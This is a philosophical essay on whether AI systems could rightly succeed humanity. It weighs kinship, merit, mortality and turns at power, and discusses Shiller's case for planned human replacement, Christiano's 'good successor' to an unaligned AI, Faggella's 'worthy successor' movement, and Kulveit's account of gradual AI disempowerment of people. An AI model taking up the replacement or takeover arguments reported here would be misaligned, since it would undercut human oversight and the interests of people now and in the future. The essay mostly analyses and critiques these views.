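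A more extreme case separates the two explanations further. Imagine a family uploads itself to a very fast computer, lives through thousands of generations there, and sends its remote descendants back a week later. Some people who insist on gradual change think this might be acceptable, provided every life in between was real and fully lived. They want the intermediate generations to exist, partly because those lives matter in themselves, and to have their say. They evidently don't care about calendar time. For the neighbours, however, a crowd of strangers has come out of the computer after only a week.

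The people who stay outside are in much the same position as humans watching AI develop. Each model might differ only slightly from the one before, but dozens of models could appear within one human generation, so the small differences could add up to a large change for people. Small differences between models also don't help with the first step in the line, from humans to an AI system, which has to connect the AIs with us.

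Speed also matters because membership depends partly on shared history, which nobody can hurry, even if everyone approves of the change. Two people can't form a ten-year friendship in a week, even if they both want to. An AI system may think much faster than a person, but the person would still need ten years to build that kind of friendship with it.

### Growth that keeps existing relationships

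Shared history is central to a theory that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes for both humans and AIs. He treats a self as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that extends, to varying degrees, into other people. A rational agent should then care about everyone's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the agent's own pattern they carry. The quantity to maximise is

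*S* = Σ *c* · *w*,

where *w* is someone's wellbeing, *c* is that person's connectedness to the agent, and the sum runs over every being that has wellbeing. This is broader than Parfit's connectedness, since it measures shared information, not just direct psychological connections.

Hendrycks suggests dividing the credit for each piece of the pattern equally among those who hold it. If memories of a marriage make up a tenth of a woman's pattern and only she and her husband have them, those memories alone give him a connectedness of 0.05. If her language makes up another tenth and 300 million people speak it, the language gives each speaker a connectedness of about a third of a billionth. He also estimates connectedness for a typical person, on a scale where all the connectedness in the world adds up to 1.

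| Relation to the person | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Close companion AI, if sentient | 0.070 |
| Each parent | 0.026 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Each colleague | 0.0026 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 0.0000000000075 |

Hendrycks calls these figures illustrative. They rest on guesses about how many hours people spend together and how fast the effects fade, and if the AI were not sentient, its figure would be zero. Hanson claims that AIs are our descendants because they will carry on human laughter, law and liberty, but under this method those things would earn each AI almost no credit, because nearly everyone already has them. An AI that had only absorbed human culture would count as a stranger, while one that had spent years with a particular person could rank above that person's parents.

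The theory also counts an update as growth if it gives an AI new abilities and keeps its character and memories, whereas an update that wipes that character and those memories destroys the AI and puts another in its place. Hendrycks applies the same test to societies. He wants AIs to enter through particular roles, build local histories and form lasting relationships, without significant autonomy until society has assimilated them. He contrasts this "pattern-cultivating growth" with "pattern terraforming", in which billions of interchangeable AI agents arrive quickly and erase the existing society to make room for an alien one.

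Hendrycks's formula gives existing society less protection than he suggests. He shows that a vast crowd of barely happy AIs could not outweigh a flourishing community, because the AIs must share the credit for whatever generic culture they have in common with it. If this culture makes up 5% of the community's pattern, the crowd's total connectedness cannot exceed 0.05, whatever its size. But the formula multiplies connectedness by wellbeing. If the community's members each have a wellbeing of 1, its total score is 1. AIs that replaced everyone and had a wellbeing of 20 each would also score 0.05 × 20 = 1, and with any higher wellbeing the formula would favour replacement. Hendrycks could answer that AIs would share much less than 5% or could never be that happy. Either way, existing relationships would be protected only if the calculation happened to favour them.

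Hendrycks accepts that connectedness also fades across human generations, because every transmission loses some information. People a million years from now would be strangers to us even if AI had never existed. On this view, children have a large advantage over most AIs as heirs in the near future, but that advantage shrinks in the more distant future. Hanson's indifference between strange humans and strange machines is therefore easier to defend for the remote future than for the next century.

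### Transformed humans and machines built from scratch

If people could become machines, their heirs would not have to be a separate lineage. Torres contrasts posthumans who are transformed humans with AIs that engineers build from scratch, which would displace people "like an invasive species". Torres does not count Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who favor the second kind of successor, because Altman argues that humans can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

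By Parfit's standards, someone who replaced parts of his brain over decades could remain strongly connected with himself from each day to the next. He could also stop if he disliked the result. Uploading a mind all at once is harder to judge. Parfit imagines a machine that records the exact state of his brain and body while destroying them, so that another machine can build a replica on Mars. The replica has all his memories and intentions, and loves his wife. Some people regard this as travel and others as death, but Parfit argues that it is about as good as ordinary survival. His argument does not extend to people whose successors are AIs built from scratch, since those AIs do not continue anyone's memories or intentions.

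Torres nevertheless thinks that both routes would end our species. Some people hope that posthumans will live alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted for other things. This argument assumes that posthumans wouldn't care about the humans they had left behind. People do look after grandparents who consume more than they produce, and transformed humans might remember being ordinary ones. But kinship doesn't guarantee good treatment, since children sometimes neglect their parents. Even if some people survive by uploading their minds, that doesn't help those who refuse to upload theirs.

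### Which conditions AI could meet

AI systems that learn from human writing have a cultural origin in humanity, no matter how closely their values match ours. This makes them more like heirs than cars from a factory are, but settlers who grew maize also inherited some culture from the people they displaced.

An AI system could also be a member of a community, since membership doesn't require birth or a human body. But other members would have to be able to recognise it over the years, rely on its promises and hold it responsible when it broke them, so having a job there wouldn't be enough. That is difficult while one model talks to millions of people at once and its developer replaces it within months. Long-lived AI systems with their own memories and a settled role in a town or hospital would have a much better claim to membership.

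Gradual, endorsed change requires a slow transition. People would need time to see how each step turned out before deciding on the next, and a real chance to refuse it. The relationships that Hendrycks values would also take years to form. Neither could happen in the ten months that the *AI 2027* scenario allows. A slower transition could start with a few AI systems in limited roles and add more as people came to know them, while humans still held most positions of power.

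AIs built from scratch can never be our genetic descendants or have a human childhood, with its long dependence on people who are older and stronger. Brain emulations would come closer, because they would at least remember a childhood. Neither difference need be decisive by itself, as adopted children and adult immigrants show. But anyone who values the unbroken human line for its own sake will see every AI built from scratch as a replacement, however slowly it arrives. For other people, much depends on how the AIs arrive. AI systems that joined human institutions over several generations, with people free to turn them away, would be a good deal like immigrants, but if the same systems took over within a few years, they would be more like the settlers, even if they knew our culture well.

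## Whether a good enough successor needs no kinship

Some philosophers and technologists think that all that matters in a successor is how good its members' lives are and how well they act, whatever their relation to us. This might be called the merit view. If it is right, a machine civilization that owed nothing to humans could be a much better successor than our own great-grandchildren.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

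The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the merit view in its plainest form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires.
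3. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that now support humans would support much better lives if they went to artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for these creatures.

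Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and argues mainly for the third. He starts from the widely accepted view that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves now by ruining the climate for people who live later. Our policy would not make those people worse off, because under a different policy different couples would have met and had different children. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. But then it is hard to see why we may decline to create a better-off population when we would have to give up little to do so. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so hardly any would be permissible if only the harms counted and never the benefits.

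The fourth premise is partly about efficiency. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive with a wellbeing of 10 could support five artificial creatures with a wellbeing of 20 each. Total wellbeing would rise from 10 to 100 and average wellbeing from 10 to 20, so supporting the creatures would be better by either measure. Shiller doesn't say which measure matters.

His conclusion is milder than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last. Anyone who wanted children could have them, and he would accept a token human population for the sake of diversity. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't claim it is a duty. These concessions make extinction rather unlikely. If one person in a hundred wanted children, had enough to replace themselves and raised them to want the same, a population of eight billion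 would shrink to about eighty million and stay there.

One objection is that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount of imperfection is best for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. He also responds to the suggestion that medicine might perfect humans instead. He argues that it is probably easier to build a good design from scratch than to repair an old one, and that even perfected humans would need farmland.

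The fifth premise seems weaker. Protecting the climate means giving up some income to benefit later humans, whereas accepting replacement would mean having no later humans at all. Many people would consider that an enormous loss, however comfortable their own old age. Shiller treats this attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex, and thinks the last humans need not despair because they would have their artificial progeny for company.

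### Handing over to an AI that nobody aligned

Shiller's creatures are good because their makers can choose every trait. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a harder case, in which developers fail to make an AI that tries to do what people want. He asked whether people should ever be glad for such an AI to have the rest of the universe.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than that. He does not assume that every AI would qualify. He thinks people tend to welcome whatever AIs choose to do because they picture AIs as children, when it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations. His example is an automated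 PepsiCo, which might spread through the galaxy pursuing some strange variant of profit.

Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it should have power, which compassionate people may confuse. An AI may have experiences that matter morally, in which case nobody should mistreat it. It doesn't follow that the AI wants good things, or that anyone should let it decide what happens to the stars. He worries that companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who hesitates to give them power will look like a moral monster.

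Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and gives a deliberately far-fetched example. People simulate an Earth and wait for evolution to produce a civilization slightly less mature than ours. They then show its members the real world and hand it over. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and receive a new one from whoever was simulating it, and all would avoid the risk of building a dangerous AI. Selfish civilizations could accept a planet without giving one up, so the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would make the same trade. He finds this attractive partly because of the golden rule, since we would want others to treat us that way.

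The simulated people would share no ancestors with us, so the example suggests that a good successor needs no kinship. But they would be good successors because a history very like ours had shaped them, and developers don't make AI systems by rerunning evolution. How much this difference matters depends on what unaligned AIs would be like. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the common assumption that they would have random or alien preferences unless people made extraordinary efforts. It suggests that many people are picturing a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Current AI systems pick up a good deal from human text, though often not what their developers intended.

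Christiano concludes that developers should try to build an aligned AI first, even if they know how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People with an aligned AI could study the question for a century and then hand over the universe if that still seemed right, whereas a handover now may be irreversible. Someone can accept this and still hold the merit view, because it is an argument about the order in which to do things. It assumes that whoever controls the aligned AI will take the time to study the question. Christiano keeps the unaligned successor as a plan B. In 2018 he guessed that it might recover a quarter of the value otherwise lost if alignment failed, but said that more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90%.

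### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who interviewed Hanson about adaptive successors, has built something of a movement around the search for a good enough successor. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he describes a "worthy successor" as an entity more capable and intelligent than humans. He also wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and kinds of experience, which he calls autopoiesis.

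In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

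Their reasons for disagreeing varied. A biologist told Samuel over drinks afterwards that humans should merge with AI, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a large AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. He accepted human extinction because of the AIs' kinship with humans, rather than their merit. On the merit view, equally happy and virtuous machines that had never read human writing should be just as welcome.

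Samuel objects that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. This gives humans a reason to want to survive, but Faggella can reply that an AI's bliss would be valuable to the AI. Samuel also concedes that humanists need a better account of which changes to humanity they would accept, because people have never stayed the same for long. When Faggella interviewed Carlsmith for The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, they discussed an heir that was a whole civilization, which could presumably still include humans.

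Musk's remark about the "biological bootloader" is also less clear than it first looked. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that he used the phrase as a warning in August 2014, tweeting that he hoped humans were not just that. In October 2026 he called it a possible success, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports that he was still warning about the dangers of AI. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December, he repeats that humans may turn out to be the boot program but says he is on humanity's team. He hopes that superintelligent AI will look after people, and wants copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. So he seems to welcome machines that outgrow humanity without wanting humanity to end.

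### Taking humanity's side

In the same interview, Musk recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to humans. Shiller makes much the same charge. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already answered a version of it in "The Human Prejudice" (2006), which defends the view that people may favour their own kind.

Williams thinks that humans matter to humans and need no further credentials for that. He doesn't claim that they matter more than anything else in the universe, since he thinks the universe has no point of view on the subject. In his example, benevolent and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth, study us fairly and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning persuasive and want to help. Williams thinks the right question to ask those humans is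 "Whose side are you on?"

A racist could ask the same question. Williams answers that people openly give "he's a human being" as a reason in ordinary moral life, whereas racists have usually felt they needed a further claim, such as that the people they mistreated were stupid. This is not entirely convincing, because some racists have been content with loyalty alone. It may be better to look at what the loyalty leads people to do. A mother who feeds her own child first does nothing wrong, but she may not take food from a neighbour's child. People who decline to create Shiller's creatures take nothing from anyone, because the creatures will never exist. Once there are AIs that can suffer, favouring humans may harm them. The partial view is therefore much stronger as a reason not to build successors than as an excuse for treating them badly afterwards.

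G. A. Cohen's "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011) offers a reason to keep humanity that does not depend on taking humanity's side. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, thought that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Anyone who would melt down a good statue to make a slightly better one cares about the amount of value in the world but not about the things that have it. Cohen distinguishes this reason from the personal value a thing has because of its connection with its owner. He would not have exchanged his worn old eraser even for one exactly like it, and he did not expect anyone else to care about it, but he thought anyone could have reason to preserve a fine building or an old college.

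If humanity is valuable in that second way, even a fair-minded alien would have some reason to leave it alone. But Cohen did not think that existing things should always be preserved, and he did not argue for conserving injustice. If Shiller's creatures would live far better than humans, Cohen's argument alone might not be enough to justify refusing the exchange. The case for keeping humanity is also less simple than the case for keeping a statue, because every person now alive will die anyway. People could instead keep a way of life that passes from one set of people to another.

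### How much present lives depend on later ones

Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt that extinction could be as painless as Shiller hopes. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living out a normal life knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He takes a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler conjectures that people in either world would lose heart about more than their own families. Researchers would see little point in starting work on a cancer cure that might take eighty years. People might also care less about writing novels, keeping up traditions or reforming institutions.

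Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death. In the infertile world, everyone already alive still lives out a natural lifespan, so the gloom can't come from fear that oneself or one's friends will die early. He infers that in some ways people depend more on strangers being born in the future than on their own survival.

Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would feel. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubts that people would stop caring about music or friendship. Scheffler himself notes that almost nobody is upset that humanity must die out eventually. People today might therefore hardly mind if humanity dwindled over many centuries, and most of the loss would fall on the last few generations.

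In Shiller's version, those generations would have artificial company, and some philosophers think that would be enough. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher describes Scheffler's collective afterlife as a set of human-like lives that continue after we die, and argues that people could provide one by building artificial offspring. He thinks this may be a better way to do so than having biological children.

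Whether a successor without kinship would be good enough seems to depend on what a person is trying to do. An engineer who builds a bridge needs someone to cross it, and an intelligent robot might do. A cancer researcher's work would be of no use to successors who can't get cancer. A novelist who writes about jealousy needs readers who can feel or at least understand it, and a family that keeps the Sabbath wants somebody to go on keeping it. AIs could meet all of these needs except the cancer researcher's if they were conscious and took up human books and customs as their own, but creatures optimised for wellbeing might have no use for any of these things.

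Shiller could ask designers to give the successors a love of novels, even if it made them slightly less efficient. The last humans would then have a good reason not to despair, because their successors would carry on something of theirs, which is one of the relations that separate a descendant from a replacement. The successors' excellence alone would not console the last humans. If astronomers in the infertile world discovered a flourishing civilization in another galaxy, the cancer researchers probably would not go cheerfully back to work.

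### Successors who feel nothing

Nearly everything so far has assumed that the successors are conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider successors that probably would not be. Unlike Shiller, they think human extinction would be a terrible loss. They propose artificial successors as insurance, in case something slow, such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus, makes extinction unavoidable.

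Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to study her sick daughter and take the girl's place if she dies. Each successor would observe one person closely and learn to reproduce that person's voice, posture, knowledge, tastes and affections. It would also receive the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. An algorithm would choose which traits all the successors should share, presumably including rationality and an aversion to harming others. There would not be enough robots for everyone, so somebody or something would have to decide whom to copy.

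Lavazza and Vilaça accept that such robots would preserve only part of what makes the human world valuable. But they think this would be better than nothing, because the robots could behave well towards one another, and even make sacrifices, without having moral feelings. The robots could also try to restart life from chemical components, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until there were conscious beings again.

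Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how much a world of unconscious AI successors would be worth. He grants that an unconscious robot could perhaps count as a continuation of the person it copied, if memories and beliefs depend only on how a system works. On some theories, knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are also good for someone who feels nothing. But Erler doubts that this amounts to much. Suppose doctors offered you extra decades of life in which you would be like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, while you finished your novel and became a brilliant pianist. Erler thinks few people would accept if nobody, including themselves, would ever consciously read the novel or hear the music. He makes the same point about a planet of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep improving at chess, science and art with no conscious being there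 to notice.

Erler's example is persuasive about the first of the two reasons, because robots that never feel anything have nobody to be kind to. It doesn't address the second, which Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) rely on in their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*. They say they want successors only if every attempt to prevent extinction fails, and that these successors might later create new conscious life. The robots would then be valuable, like a seed bank, for what they might produce. How valuable depends on how likely they are to succeed, and nobody has any idea how likely that is.

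Erler also raises a practical difficulty. If the threat is a superintelligent AI, it might well want the computers the successors need. A network of friendly AIs strong enough to protect the successors could presumably have protected the humans too. He suggests reading the proposal as a case for building conscious successors, whose value would be much less open to doubt.

But people may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that companies will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious. Shiller concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know. In the earlier example, one person's resources gave a total wellbeing of 10, or 100 if they went to artificial creatures. If the creatures have a probability *p* of feeling anything, their expected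 total is 100*p*, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is above 10%. Someone who maximised only the expected total would therefore replace humanity even if the machines were 85% likely to feel nothing.

Most people would probably reject that gamble, and not necessarily out of prejudice against machines. If the machines turned out to be empty, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Humans who stayed could keep investigating and make room for artificial minds later, much as Christiano recommends. This caution doesn't depend on kinship, so supporters of the merit view should share it.

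### Why parents don't choose the best heirs

Shiller compares replacement with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one expected to have the best life. He adds artificial children to the candidates. But Savulescu's parents are choosing among children who would all be theirs, so kinship is guaranteed before they compare merits. If a maternity ward offered to exchange every newborn for a healthier and cleverer one, hardly any parents would agree, although they all want their children to be healthy and clever.

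Parents do not leave the world to the best available heirs, and few people think they should have to. If merit were the test, a small country might have to leave its land to whichever foreigners would live best on it. People accept ordinary succession even though many of the young are no wiser or happier than the old, so their acceptance is no evidence that merit alone makes a successor acceptable. Someone who holds that view has to defend AI succession without the family comparison.

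The kinship and merit arguments also don't combine well. Hanson asks people to forgive AIs' strangeness because AIs are family. On the merit view, the successors have earned their place, so nothing about them needs forgiving. That view would give no reason to hand anything over to a cruel or empty AI, even if it counted as family.

The merit view fits turnover within institutions much better than it fits Shiller's proposal. A hospital should appoint the best surgeon it can find, even a stranger, and an AI that operates more safely than any human would be a strong candidate. But a hospital appoints good surgeons to help its patients, and Shiller's proposal is more like replacing the patients with healthier ones.

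## Death forces succession by children but not by AI

A hospital has to replace its surgeons sooner or later, because surgeons grow old. Whole generations grow old too, and this suggests an objection to the comparison with AI that doesn't depend on the successors' kinship or merit:

1. Everyone now alive will die, so the only alternative to having successors is that nobody follows.
2. This necessity is what makes generational succession acceptable.
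3. No such necessity hands the world to AI, since people's children could take it over instead.
4. So the fact that generational succession is acceptable gives no support to AI succession.

Premise 1 is true for now, although death guarantees only that the old will leave, not who will replace them. Premise 2 is more doubtful. Necessity can make resignation sensible without making the outcome acceptable, as when a farmer resigns himself to a drought. People also seem more than resigned to the young taking over, since they train and promote young people and would be alarmed if there were none. One test of the premise is whether the young would still have a claim to influence if nobody had to die.

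### If nobody aged

In the model country whose adults live from 21 to 81, half of all adults are in their first 30 years of adulthood. If adulthood lasted 600 years and the population stayed the same size, births would fall to a tenth of their former number and that group would shrink to 5% of adults. Replacing half of the adults would take 300 years instead of 30.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought such a change would be a disaster, and explained why in a 1991 lecture in Amsterdam, *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, 2009). The burden is that a living thing can die at any moment, because it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to stay alive. The blessing is that everyone must die eventually. Jonas borrows Hannah Arendt's word "natality" for the fact that each person begins life in a world where others have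 long been at home. Newcomers see things for the first time and ask questions that their elders have stopped asking, and the old make room for them by dying. Jonas therefore thinks that, for humanity's common good, we must not extend life beyond its natural limit.

Jonas also thinks endless life would be bad for the person living it. A mind can hold only so much, so someone who lived indefinitely would either lose the past, and their identity with it, or live in the past with no real present. In old age, he was still moved by the art he had long loved but found new art foreign. An ageless person who enjoyed new painting could disagree. The point about newcomers is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on what the old enjoy.

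In *Against Life Extension*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly argues that slower generational turnover would slow political and social change, because most people's basic outlook settles by early adulthood, even as people needed to adapt faster to new technology. He once told an editor who was keen on longevity that he didn't look forward to hearing the same libertarian ideas a hundred years later. The American surveys that Vaisey and Kiley analysed give some support to his claim that outlooks settle early.

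### What happens when a star scientist dies

Fukuyama mentions an old joke that economics advances one funeral at a time, which echoes a remark by the physicist Max Planck. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested the idea in biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, half of them at 61 or younger.

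A search algorithm found the articles closest in subject to each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life. The researchers treated each cluster as a small subfield and compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. To make the comparison fair, they built the second group around papers from the same journal and year as those in the first, with similar numbers of authors and citations and stars of similar age.

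Output in the two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths. Afterwards, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise kept growing and had fully offset the fall after five years. It was concentrated in work that other scientists later cited heavily.

| How often other scientists cited the papers | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
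|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Most-cited 1% | +38% |

The changes in the three lowest groups are small enough to be chance, but the others are not.

The results only partly fit Planck's picture of stubborn old scientists giving way to a new generation. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they were not necessarily young. Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with an above-average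 number of citations, compared with 4% after the deaths of other stars. Newcomers also seemed to hold back where the star's collaborators still had influence over grants and journals, though the evidence for this is weaker.

So the study is evidence that a field can gain when a dominant person leaves, but not quite evidence for the benefits of death or youth. A star's retirement might have had the same effect. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier working paper that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long", which is a complaint about tenure rather than lifespan. The figures also leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show that the field gained overall. The researchers warn against applying the results even to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, and politics is even less similar to the fields they studied.

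If long tenure is the problem, people who didn't age could limit it by law. An opinion piece in Merion West argues that entrenched American politicians are a reason for term limits, not shorter lives. In Gizmodo's *Will Old People Take Over the World?*, James Hughes, who favours longer lives, likewise blames small, unaccountable elites of any age.

Dictators don't obey term limits, but Anders Sandberg points out that few die of natural causes, because the people around them usually remove them first. He expects an end to ageing to matter more in universities than in dictatorships. A commenter on *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this argument only partly reassuring, because even one dictator who lasted for centuries could do enormous harm.

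### Whether the old would owe the young a turn

In *New Methuselahs* (2018), a qualified defence of life extension, the philosopher John K. Davis asks what people who can't afford longer lives, or don't want them, would suffer if others lived much longer. One danger is overpopulation. In Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, he proposes a policy called Forced Choice, under which people may extend their lives or have as many children as they wish, but not both.

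Davis projects that a billion people who lived to 150 on average and had 1.5 children per woman would triple in number within 125 years and then level off at three billion. The population would eventually fall, because each generation would be smaller than the one before. But people who live longer overlap with more of their descendants, so the crowding could last a long time. Davis calculates that a limit of 0.5 children per woman would keep the increase to about a third. He thinks this limit wouldn't wrong anyone, since people would accept it in exchange for longer lives, and a right to life may not include a right to more than a normal lifespan.

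Forced Choice stops the old from crowding out the young, but mostly by keeping the number of young people small, and it doesn't determine who holds power. In *How much life does a man need?*, Lewis objects on behalf of the people who would never exist. He argues that the universe can support only a finite amount of life, so anyone who takes more leaves less for others, and that extra life does more good when it goes to someone who would otherwise have had little or none.

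For example, if a life is worth the square root of its length in years, one life of 160 years is worth 12.6, while two lives of 80 years are worth 17.9 together. But four lives of 40 years would be worth 25.3, and Lewis accepts that the ideal lifespan may well be shorter than the present one. People who find that hard to believe will probably doubt that creating a new person does as much good as helping someone who already exists. Lewis also says his argument works the same whether the new individuals are humans or AIs, so it gives no reason to favor future humans over AIs.

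A simpler case involves only people who exist. In an imaginary country where nobody ages, the same four hundred competent and kind people have held every ministry, judgeship and large company for three centuries. A woman of forty will never hold any of these positions, and neither will her children. One official may have no duty to step down for one newcomer, but if no official ever steps down, newcomers live permanently under other people's government. Most people would probably think the newcomers had a fair claim to some of the positions, through elections, rotation or term limits.

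This counts heavily against premise 2. Death forces a transfer that the old would partly owe the young anyway. Supporters of AI succession might argue that if the old should make way even when they don't have to, perhaps humanity should too. But the officials owed the young a turn, and a lasting AI succession would end human turns.

### Turns at running the world

Each human generation has power for a time, then passes it to another that will also have it for a time. Suppose people have influence from the age of 51 until they die at 81. Someone born in 1985 has influence from 2036 to 2066, and someone born in 2015 has it from 2066 to 2096. If AI systems take control permanently in 2066, the person born in 1985 has had the full thirty years, and someone born in 2000 has had fifteen. The person born in 2015 never has any influence, and neither does anyone born later.

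So every generation loses control, but the losses are very unequal. Suppose four sisters inherit a boat and agree to have it for a summer each, starting with the eldest. If the eldest gives the boat away when her summer ends, she loses nothing, because she would have had to hand it over anyway, but her sisters lose their summers. She can't defend herself by saying that each of them would have had to give up the boat eventually.

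Turns at holding power have always been unequal among humans. Most people in every generation have had little power, and some whole groups have had none. But later members of those groups could still gain a share, as women did when they won the vote. A lasting AI succession would remove that chance for everyone. The argument from turns is better than a simple appeal to tradition because it doesn't assume that the existing distribution of power is fair.

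The argument is weaker against outcomes in which humanity dies out. If humans survive a handover, every later generation would miss its turn, but it is unclear whether people who never exist can lose one. Young people alive at the time would still lose theirs, and anyone the AIs killed would have a far more serious complaint. But the case against a peaceful extinction must rest mostly on other grounds, such as the loss of humanity itself.

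AI systems might also have a claim to a turn in power. If some of them had interests of their own and were members of society, their situation would resemble that of the forty-year-old in the ageless country. But she can claim only a share of the positions, not all of them permanently. AIs that governed for thirty years and then gave power back would deprive humans of one turn at most. The objection is therefore to permanent succession, and it applies equally to ageless humans who never give up power.

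Jonas valued newcomers partly because each is different, and he opposed cloning people for that reason. A million copies of one AI model would lack that difference, so his praise of newcomers does not clearly favour AI, even though developers bring out new models every few months.

Some people would gladly give up their turn to govern if AIs governed better. They can give up their own influence, but whether they can also give up their grandchildren's depends on who has the right to agree to an optional handover.

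If humans could no longer have children, as in P. D. James's novel, machines would be the only possible heirs. Many people who would refuse AI succession today might welcome it in that world. Leaving the world to AI would then deprive no later human of a turn, so necessity does matter, though not in the way premise 2 suggests.

### Whether AI succession is optional

Premise 3 assumes that people can decide against AI succession. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, thinks they can't. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

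1. No government or other organisation represents humanity as a whole and can decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable.

Sutton added that people can choose how to regard these successors. He favours treating AIs as offspring and taking pride in their achievements, rather than treating them as strangers and being horrified.

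The fourth step is doubtful for individuals, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It is more plausible for a large population of machines that can do nearly all the work. But Sutton's conclusion also leaves room for enhanced humans, who could be people's children in the ordinary sense. So even if he is right, AIs built from scratch need not take over.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could gain power without any AI system seizing it. Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work. A firm that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than one whose managers check every decision. It can copy a good AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a good employee takes years to train. It also avoids minimum wages, social security contributions and many of the rules that protect human workers. Firms that keep close human oversight then lose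 business to firms that don't. As people see which jobs are disappearing, they stop learning the skills those jobs require, which makes humans even less competitive.

In the United States, payment for work has stayed at about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. They could ask the state to protect their jobs, but the firms that profit from AI would have more money to spend on changing laws and opinions. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might lose their influence even if they stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues think people might even become unable to afford necessities, because AI systems could make more profitable use of the land and energy needed to produce them.

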